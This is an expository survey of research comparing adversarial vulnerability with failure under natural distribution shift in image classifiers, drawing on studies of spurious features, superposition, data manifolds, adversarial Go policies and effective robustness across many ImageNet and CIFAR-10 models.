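A classifier that identifies ducks by the water around them will fail on ducks in fields, but a faint perturbation cannot turn a lake into a meadow. A classifier that relies on feather texture may work on photos from every country and still be easy to fool with small perturbations. The same feature causes both failures only when the classifier relies on something like the sensor pattern. Gilmer and Hendrycks were right that training a model to use whatever predicts the label can cause both failures, but each may come from a different feature.

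### Why training uses features it does not need

The background gives a classifier useful information when the animal is half hidden, but classifiers also use it when the animal's shape is enough to identify it. One common explanation is that training produces classifiers that rely on whatever is simplest to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues set up tasks in which neither missing information nor simplicity explains why a classifier would use a spurious feature, such as the background. In these tasks, the core feature, such as the animal's shape, predicts the label perfectly and a linear boundary is enough to separate the classes by it, while the spurious feature is right only most of the time.

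In one task, a linear classifier had to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Each input contained one extra number, standing for a background colour, which usually matched the label in training and was always its opposite in testing. The more often it matched in training, the lower the test accuracy was. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this to two mechanisms they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

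Geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, the flat boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training items. Equivalently, it is the rule with the smallest weights that gives every training item a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, reaching that score with core features required larger weights as the number of training items grew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that larger sets contain more of the rare, hard items. There are many animals on the usual background, so they include hard cases, while the few on the unusual background need only small weights.

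Suppose that a core reading is positive for camels and negative for cows, and that sand counts as +1 and grass as −1. The hardest of the many camels on sand has a core reading of 0.1, and the hardest of the few on grass has a reading of 1. The values for cows are the same with the signs reversed. A rule that ignores the background needs a core weight of 10 to give the hardest camel a score of 1. A rule with a core weight of 1.82 and a background weight of 0.82 also gives both camels a score of 1, and the combined size of its weights is only about 2. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the background. A camel on grass with a core reading of 0.1 gets a score of 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, so the classifier labels it a cow.

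For linear classifiers on tasks of this kind, Nagarajan and colleagues proved bounds on the background weight w. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the unusual group alone, divided by the size needed for all the items. Then

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

In the camel example, r is 0.1, so w is between 0.37 and 9. As the unusual group shrinks, r approaches 0 and the lower bound on w approaches 1, so changing the background can reverse the answer on items near the boundary. If the two groups are equally demanding, r is 1 and w must be 0.

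Statistical skew arises even when the geometry is harmless. If every core reading is exactly 1 or −1, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that usually trains a model, still gives it some. At the start, all items have about the same loss, so each step changes a feature's weight in proportion to its average association with the label. If the background agrees with the label in a share p of the items, its weight grows in proportion to 2p − 1. With p = 0.9, it grows 80% as fast as the core weight.

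Later training steps reduce this weight, but they are small because the loss is already small. The background's influence relative to the core feature fades only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring the training time. A stronger correlation slows this further.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues took a balanced training set and duplicated the items whose spurious feature agreed with the label, until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Exact copies leave the geometry of the data unchanged, but networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the spurious feature, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 images with an added coloured line.

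Geometric skew may also explain some adversarial perturbations. It favours large spurious features, which a small perturbation cannot reverse. When the background signal in the camel example is weakened from ±1 to ±0.01, the max-margin classifier derives about 1% of the hardest camel's score from the background, compared with 82% before. But a faint feature can have the same effect as a large one if it covers many pixels. A signal of 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixels has an ℓ2 size of 1, and an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02 could reverse it.

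Nagarajan and colleagues found a spurious feature in photographs of cats and dogs, one that people would probably miss. They tinted the photographs so that most were bluish in training and all were greenish in testing. The tint was not correlated with the label, yet a network's accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more. They attributed the fall to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. They did not test whether an adversary could exploit the same feature.

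Their proofs cover linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, and they stress that even in this setting no single mechanism explains every failure under spurious correlation. This is a reason to doubt that one mechanism explains both natural and adversarial failures.

### The superposition account

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples arise from the way a network stores its features. At each layer, a network represents an input as a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than n features must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

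Let aᵢ be the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. Reading off feature j then gives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The sum is interference. It stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent from any one of them, and the network can suppress what little remains. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reviews experiments in which small trained models pack in more features than dimensions under just these conditions.

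An adversary can make the interference between features add up. Suppose a hundred features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the adversary can change any feature's strength by at most 0.05. Changing the target directly raises its reading by 0.05, and changing the other hundred in the right directions raises it by another 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and the models became more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training then reduced both. They could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed adversarially trained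 networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. In small synthetic classifiers, they calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps between class directions. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated one, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score 0. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

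Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the remaining classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version classified 58.7% of clean images correctly, and the ten-dimensional version 89.3%. The account therefore works best on a network too inaccurate for most people to use, and attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional network, where the overlaps predicted little. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

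*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against a simple causal story. If superposition were the main cause, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this by estimating how many features a layer effectively uses, again with sparse autoencoders. In two-class tasks, adversarial training increased the number up to twofold. In ten-class tasks, it cut the number by as much as 60%, though sufficiently wide networks gained features even there. Part of the conflict with Gorton and Lewis may come from the measures, since they inferred superposition from reconstruction error and Bereska and colleagues inferred it from a count of effective features.

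Superposition and the explanation from data could both be correct. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. This requires the new network to arrange its features in a similar way, and Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the data can cause it to do so. In their synthetic task, only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the input features were independent and the networks arranged them differently, compared with 98% when correlations across all the classes fixed the arrangement.

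This account fits natural shift less well. Interference stays small because ordinary inputs activate few features at once, and Stevinson and colleagues describe attacks as activating combinations that natural data never produce. Interference could cause many errors under natural shift only if photos from new photographers or places also produced such combinations. Unusually cluttered scenes might do so, which could be tested, but neither Stevinson and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis tested natural shifts. A classifier can also mislabel a duck in a field without any interference, because it may represent the bird and the grass well, in directions at right angles to each other, and still give the grass too much weight.

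## The view that an adversary poses a separate problem

The explanations so far attribute both failures to the model or its training data. A third view distinguishes the failures by where the inputs come from. Photographs from a new city are the same whatever classifier receives them, whereas an adversary chooses inputs because the classifier gets them wrong. Retraining the classifier on photographs from the new city does not change the city, but an adversary can respond to retraining by searching for new inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

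The distribution of an adversary's inputs depends on the model f, so we can write it Q_f. Developers can use a labelled sample from a natural shift Q to test every later version of the model. But a sample from Q_f describes the attacks on one version and goes out of date when f changes. The same is true of a test set that people collected by searching for one model's errors.

### One mistake, repeated

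Goodfellow (2019) pointed out in *A Research Agenda* that an attacker can break either half of the i.i.d. assumption. Altering the test images breaks the "identical" half, because the altered images no longer come from P. Most research on adversarial perturbations concerns this case, in which the original images still arrive at random. An attacker can also break the "independent" half by submitting one image many times, even without altering it.

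Suppose that a CIFAR-10 classifier gets r = 2% of ordinary test images wrong and that an attacker may submit m = 10,000 images. The attacker submits random test images until the classifier gets one wrong, which takes 1/r = 50 attempts on average, and then resubmits that image for the other 9,950. The classifier gets 9,951 of the 10,000 wrong, an error rate of 99.51%. Its accuracy on independent items from P is still 98%, but that accuracy no longer limits the harm an attacker can cause.

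Leaving out the first mistake, Goodfellow writes the error rate under this attack as

(m − 1/r)/m,

which approaches 1 as m grows, for any r above zero. To keep it at 5% over 10,000 attempts, he calculates, r would have to be about 0.0001, which may be out of reach on tasks where some items are ambiguous. The true requirement is stricter. His formula gives every attacker the average waiting time, but some find a mistake much sooner. If r is 1 in 9,500, averaging over all attackers gives an error rate of about 38%, and bringing that average down to 5% takes an r of about 1 in 97,000.

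Adversarial training does not help here, because it generally does not lower r and often raises it. Randomizing the model's answers helps only partly. If the model's most likely answer to some image is wrong, the right answer has probability at most one half, so an attacker who repeats that image causes an error at least half the time. Letting the model decline doubtful images lowers r, but the attacker can repeat any mistake that remains.

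Goodfellow concluded that a model has to keep changing while it is in use. His simplest example stores every input and gives no answer to any it has already received, which reduces the error rate under this attack to r or less. He offered it as an illustration, not a practical defence. An attacker could get around it by adding slight noise to each repeated input, or by using a private copy of the model to collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance. The rule would also block honest requests, such as when two people ask a spam filter about the same email.

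That last case shows that independence can fail without an attacker. A filter that misclassifies one newsletter makes the same mistake for every subscriber. An attacker looks for such a mistake and then triggers it repeatedly.

How much this matters depends on what an attacker risks by failing. Someone who wants to spread a fake video can upload candidates from anonymous accounts until one gets past a detector. If 1% of fakes pass, that takes a hundred uploads on average, and the successful video can then circulate without limit. Someone trying to fool a face recognition system at a guarded gate risks arrest at every attempt, so a low average error rate deters intruders unless they can buy the same system and test disguises at home.

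### On and off the data manifold

One difference between the two problems is that an attacker can use the same mistake repeatedly. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) instead asked where the mistakes lie.

A manifold is a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, as the Earth's surface has two dimensions in a three-dimensional space. The data manifold is the surface formed by the images a data source can produce. An on-manifold adversarial example is a misclassified image that the source could have produced and whose correct label is unchanged. An off-manifold example is one the source could not have produced.

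Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Stutz and colleagues built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and draws it in 28 by 28 pixels. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine all 784 pixel values, so the images lie on a six-dimensional surface.

They attacked classifiers of these letters in two ways. The ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The on-manifold attack could change only the numbers that control the drawing, such as the letter's tilt, so it always produced a proper picture of the same letter.

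Stutz and colleagues searched for the point on the surface nearest to each image from the ordinary attack. That point was almost always the original image, which means the perturbation had left the surface at nearly a right angle.

They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. Larger training sets lowered the test error, and the on-manifold attack succeeded less often as the test error fell. The ordinary attack succeeded about equally often regardless of the test error, except against networks with adversarial training. The pattern also appeared on real images of handwritten characters, clothing and faces, for which they had to estimate the manifold. The link between test error and on-manifold attacks was weaker on clothing.

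A budget of 0.3 is large, and an attack that nearly always succeeds could hide real differences between networks. But for the face images, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average size of the perturbations and reached the same conclusion.

This result partly supports each side. On-manifold examples are ordinary generalisation errors, and more data from P reduces them. Off-manifold examples are largely independent of generalisation, at least when only the amount of training data varies. Stutz and colleagues expected that other network designs or training methods might behave differently, but only comparisons across many models can settle whether they do.

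Natural shift does not fit neatly into either category. FONTS never rotates a letter by more than 90 degrees, so upside-down letters would be a distribution shift. They would lie outside the range of the training data, but they would extend the surface in a direction that the program already uses. The ordinary attack instead moves an image off the surface, along the other 778 dimensions. Stutz and colleagues measured generalisation only on new images from the same source, so their result does not show how errors under natural shift relate to either kind of adversarial example.

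### Why better test scores leave off-manifold errors in place

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) trace off-manifold errors to the number of unused dimensions. Depending on the method, they estimate that MNIST images vary in about 13 to 38 of their 784 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images in about 9 to 32 of their 3,072.

In their mathematical model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has its own small, fixed offset in the unused dimensions. A fully trained two-layer network gives these offsets some weight. This doesn't reduce accuracy on new items from the same source, because they have the same offsets. But an adversary can shift all the unused dimensions at once. As the number of these dimensions grows, each has to move less, and the perturbation needed to cause an error, measured in the ℓ∞ norm, shrinks towards zero.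 Increasing the resolution of photographs without adding useful detail should therefore make a classifier easier to attack.

The offsets correlate with the label, so they resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The manifold and useful-feature explanations may therefore overlap.

Training on a huge, varied dataset does not seem to close the gap. Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and estimated that the inputs it matches strongly with a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" vary in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions. The estimate was about the same for a meaningless string of letters.

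Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, questioned whether most adversarial failures occur because inputs leave the manifold. They approximated the manifold with a generative model, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers, and attacked classifiers by changing those numbers. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

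| Training | Clean images | Attack on pixels | Attack through the generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| On perturbed pixels | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| On adversarial images from the generative model | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| On both | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |

Training against one attack gave little protection from the other, so the distinction between them matters in practice. The clean accuracy results fit less well with the idea that on-manifold robustness is simply generalisation. On-manifold training raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 78.1% but lowered it by 13 points on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues had warned that any benefit depends on how closely the generative model matches the real data.

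Xiao and colleagues also found that attacks through the generative model succeeded more often on CIFAR-10, but the two attacks had different budgets, and a small change to the generative model's input can alter an image greatly. To compare attacks of equal size, they confined perturbations to the 500 directions in which training images vary most, and then to the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy was 12% under the first attack and 22% under the second, so errors are evidently plentiful in both sets of directions. But if CIFAR-10 images vary in only 9 to 32 dimensions, most of the 500 high-variance directions may lead off the manifold too. Using a closer approximation of the manifold, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) reports that off-manifold examples lie much nearer to the original image than on-manifold ones,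 which is why an unrestricted search usually finds them first.

### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. An adversary can only make legal moves, so it can't use imperceptible perturbations. The program KataGo learned by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. It searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

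Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early. After they added a rule to KataGo against early passing, that attacker lost all 1,000 games. A new attacker, trained against the protected version, got KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

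Training the ring attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the attacker lost to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, but after further training it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. For the first, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table combines results from both studies.

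| Defender | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original ring attacker | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Same attacker after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
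| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker after more training | 65,536 | 78% |

Some of these rates come from only 50 games. Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring, whose shape or contents differed in ways a human would hardly find important. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which the December 2023 version of KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and lost 91% of games at 512 visits.

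Ring positions are rare when KataGo plays itself, so one could call the original failure an out-of-distribution error. Retraining worked as it would for a natural shift, because KataGo learned to handle the positions it had been shown. Unlike a natural shift, however, an attacker can adapt by training again. Tseng and colleagues concluded that any fixed attack is easy to stop, but none of their defences withstood an attacker that adapted. They also noted in 2024 that large language models still failed badly on adversarial inputs.

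### Can an adversary only find errors that exist?

Those who see a single problem reply that an adversary finds errors a fixed model already has, so a model with fewer errors should be harder to attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) made this case in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* with what they called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits unaltered items and hopes for a mistake. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, and many had made it easier by raising the test error.

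The Go results partly support the reply. After nine rounds of training, the separately trained attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, so removing known errors made new ones harder to exploit. Gilmer and colleagues also cite a synthetic, high-dimensional dataset on which networks were nearly as robust in the ℓ2 norm as their test error allowed, so making them much more robust required reducing that error.

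But on the same dataset, an adversary reliably found errors even when the test error was below 10⁻⁸. At that rate, someone submitting random items would need more than 100 million attempts on average to find one. Nobody had shown such a tight link between test error and robustness for real images. Stutz and colleagues' results count against one, since a lower test error did not make the ordinary attack less successful.

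Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, argued in a dissenting section of his own that security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. He considered the volume of errors usually irrelevant to security, so he disagreed with the view that the goal should be to reduce errors across the whole input space, on and off the manifold. One standard attack moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, whichever raises the loss. The images it produces occupy no volume in the space of possible images, yet most undefended models misclassify them.

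Goodfellow recommended choosing between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In a comparison he cited, a defended model was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The comparison used a ten-step attack, and a stronger attack could raise that threshold.

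## Do models that withstand one also withstand the other?

If out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial perturbations expose the same weakness, a model that resists one should tend to resist the other. Researchers can check this by testing many models on both, but they have to account for ordinary accuracy, because better models usually make fewer errors on every kind of input. Suppose every model loses 10 points of accuracy on photographs from a new city and keeps half its accuracy under attack. The two results would be perfectly correlated across models, but only because both depend on ordinary accuracy.

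The deciding comparison is therefore between equally accurate models. If those that resist adversarial perturbations also do better under distribution shift, the two failures are more likely to share a cause. If they do no better, the causes are probably mostly separate.

### Rebuilt test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of a very mild natural shift by collecting new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr that were uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and for CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the collection that had supplied the first set. They also copied the original labelling instructions. Every model they tested lost accuracy on the new images.

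| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model of 2018 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet with 110 layers | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The ranking of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third place, and AlexNet stayed in 64th.

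Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the test sets was an unlikely cause of the lower scores on new images, although they could not exclude the possibility that reuse had inflated every model's original score by about the same amount. Researchers had tuned their models against the same images for almost ten years, which could have inflated the scores. If so, later models, which had gone through more tuning, should have gained less on new images than on old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the original images came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Chance was not the cause either, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point.

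The researchers suspected that the new images were slightly harder. At least ten online workers had judged whether each candidate photograph showed the named object, and the researchers chose images so that the share of workers who said yes matched the original set. Models scored 12 points lower on this matched set than on the original. When the researchers instead chose the images that workers had accepted most often, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original. Both new sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

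*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Ten judgements give a noisy estimate, and most candidates on Flickr were less clear than the photographs in ImageNet, so a candidate with a high score was often a mediocre picture that its ten workers happened to accept. When 40 new workers judged each image, they accepted the originals 85.2% of the time and the replacements 80.7%. Correcting for this difference explained about 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop. The remaining 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) could come from test-set reuse or from some other shift, and the data could not separate the two.

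The rebuilt ImageNet set, called ImageNetV2, is therefore mostly a test on less clear photographs. This helps explain why the models kept their order. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose, each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)).

Changing μ or σ lowers or raises every classifier's accuracy in a predictable way, so skill determines the ranking on both sets.

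They also tested one CIFAR-10 network that had been adversarially trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues. Its accuracy on the new images was almost exactly what one would expect of an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the old images.

### Effective robustness

To make that comparison exact, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

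ρ = accuracy on Q − β(accuracy on P),

where β gives the accuracy on Q that one would expect from a standard model with that accuracy on P. They estimated β by fitting a line to models trained without any special robustness method.

For ImageNetV2, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted can serve as β:

accuracy on new images = 1.11 × accuracy on original images − 20.2.

Suppose that model A scores 80% on the original images and 75% on the new ones, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both sets. But a standard model with A's original accuracy would score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new images, so A's effective robustness is 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points. The expected score for B is 79.7%, and its effective robustness is −3.7. (The line was fitted to models with at most 83% accuracy, so the figure for B is an extrapolation.)

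A method can have high effective robustness without being useful. If a method lowered a standard model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on the original images and from 68.6% to 62% on the new ones, its effective robustness would rise from 0 to +4.5, because a model that scores 70% on the original images is expected to score only 57.5% on the new ones. But accuracy on the new images would have fallen by 6.6 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy on the new images relative robustness, and they look for methods that improve both measures.

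### A comparison of 204 image classifiers

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models ranged from AlexNet to the best networks of 2020. Of these, 86 used a method meant to make them more robust, such as adversarial training, and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The conditions included 38 corruptions, several adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts.

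Many of the special methods worked well on the synthetic changes they were meant for, but the gains seldom carried over to natural shifts. Across the models with special training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial perturbations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The other natural shifts led to similar conclusions overall.

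Two kinds of natural shift were partial exceptions. One test used short runs of nearly identical video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst. On the two video collections, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But their relative robustness was negative, so standard models still got more of the worst frames right. This test also mixes the two failures, because the frames are natural but the choice of frame depends on the model, as in an adversarial attack.

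The other exception was ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network did better there by both measures, with an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Adversarially robust models can therefore also be robust to a large natural shift, but the benefit depends on the shift.

Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and its gains on ImageNetV2 were small. EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million additional images, lost 7.5 points there. A standard model with the same original accuracy would have lost 8.6, so EfficientNet-L2 had an effective robustness of 1.1. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23, so quantity alone was not enough. Shrinking the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size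 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

Taori and colleagues also included ImageNet-A, which other researchers had made by keeping only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Selecting photographs by one model's errors had produced a test that was especially hard for that model and weaker ones.

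### Why accuracy under shift follows ordinary accuracy

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found lines like those of Recht and Taori beyond ImageNet and related datasets, for satellite images and wildlife photographs. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and applied Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies before fitting a line, which made the fit closer. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

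| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
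| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Where R² is 0.996, ordinary accuracy explains all but 0.4% of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy, so other differences between the models, including in adversarial robustness, can explain at most 0.4% more. Ordinary accuracy predicts adversarial accuracy much less well. Miller and colleagues note that models with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely under attack, depending on how they were trained.

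They explain the contrast with a simple example. Let the inputs of two classes form round clouds centred at μ and −μ in d dimensions, each with standard deviation σ, and let the classifier be linear, with a weight vector θ of length 1. Its accuracy on P satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) = θ · μ/σ.

A shift now multiplies μ by α, adds a movement of length β in some direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. The new accuracy satisfies

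Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P) + (β/γσ) θ · Δ.

The first term gives the same straight line for every classifier. The second depends on how closely Δ lines up with the weights. If Δ is unrelated to the classifier, θ · Δ is typically about 1/√d in size, so in high dimensions it is close to zero and the classifiers stay close to the line. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a Δ that points directly opposite to one classifier's weights but hardly affects another classifier with the same accuracy.

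With d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, α = γ = 1 and β = σ, a classifier with 95% accuracy on P would typically gain or lose about 0.2 points if Δ were random, but its accuracy would fall to about 74% if an adversary chose Δ against it. The gap reflects the same factor of √d that separates random noise from adversarial perturbations when a decision boundary is flat. The example supports the view that an adversary poses a separate problem, since the line appears only when the shift is independent of the model. But the theory is about linear classifiers on idealised data, and not all natural shifts fit it.

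The clearest exception is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection, where the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also gave a poor fit, with an R² of 0.44. When Miller and colleagues replaced it with noise whose pixels varied together as they do in real CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93.

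Training on other data can also move models off the line. Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 stayed on the line for CIFAR-10.2, but a similar procedure changed the relation for wildlife photographs. ImageNet networks that labelled CIFAR-10 images without further training lost less accuracy on the rebuilt set than the line predicted. They still lost some, which suggests that the usual drop comes partly from fitting CIFAR-10 and partly from harder images in the rebuilt set.

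The line can even slope downwards. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with features irrelevant to the task can make models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift. Researchers therefore have to measure effective robustness against a line fitted for the particular shift, and the measure means little where no line fits.

### Adversarial robustness under distribution shift

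The studies so far measured adversarial robustness on familiar images. A deployed model may face an adversary and unfamiliar images together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested how well adversarial robustness survives in that situation. They covered 706 models, of which 187 came from published work and the rest they trained themselves. The benchmark has two parts:

- **Dataset shifts.** There are 23 of these: 15 corruptions, and four natural shifts each for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The adversary attacks the shifted images in the way the model met in training.
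- **Unseen attacks.** The images are ordinary, but the adversary uses one of six other methods. Two use a larger budget or a different norm. The others recolour the image, distort its geometry, or limit the change by a learned measure of visual similarity.

The table gives the average loss in adversarial robustness, meaning the percentage of images that a model still labels correctly under attack.

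| Models trained on | Loss under dataset shifts | Loss under unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ perturbations | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 perturbations | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ perturbations | 27 points | 22 points |

Li and colleagues report that the most robust models lose the most robustness under distribution shift, and they interpret this as diminishing returns. In their list of leading CIFAR-10 models, the top one fell from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% over both kinds of shift, and the bottom one from 43.3% to 25.0%. The top model lost more points (30.6 against 18.3), but the two lost about the same share of their original robustness, 43% and 42%. In this pair, a roughly constant fraction of the progress on ordinary images survives the shift, so the comparison does not show that such progress is wasted.

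Li and colleagues found that, for most dataset shifts, adversarial robustness on familiar images closely predicted adversarial robustness on shifted ones, with R² above 0.9. The same was true of ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. But on CIFAR-10, adversarial robustness on familiar images did not predict accuracy on shifted ones, and ordinary accuracy did not predict adversarial robustness under shift. On ImageNet, these last two relations were weak. Li and colleagues attribute the weak or absent relations to the different compromises that models make between accuracy and robustness.

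Their results for individual training methods come closer to the crux, because they include effective robustness.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under dataset shifts | Effective robustness | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck, designed for corruptions | 96.5% | 83.5% | +5.4 | 1.0% |
| PLAT, designed for corruptions | 94.7% | 80.3% | +4.0 | 0.1% |
| Against recolouring | 93.4% | 78.0% | +2.8 | 8.5% |
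| Against geometric distortion | 86.2% | 66.8% | −1.6 | 0.1% |
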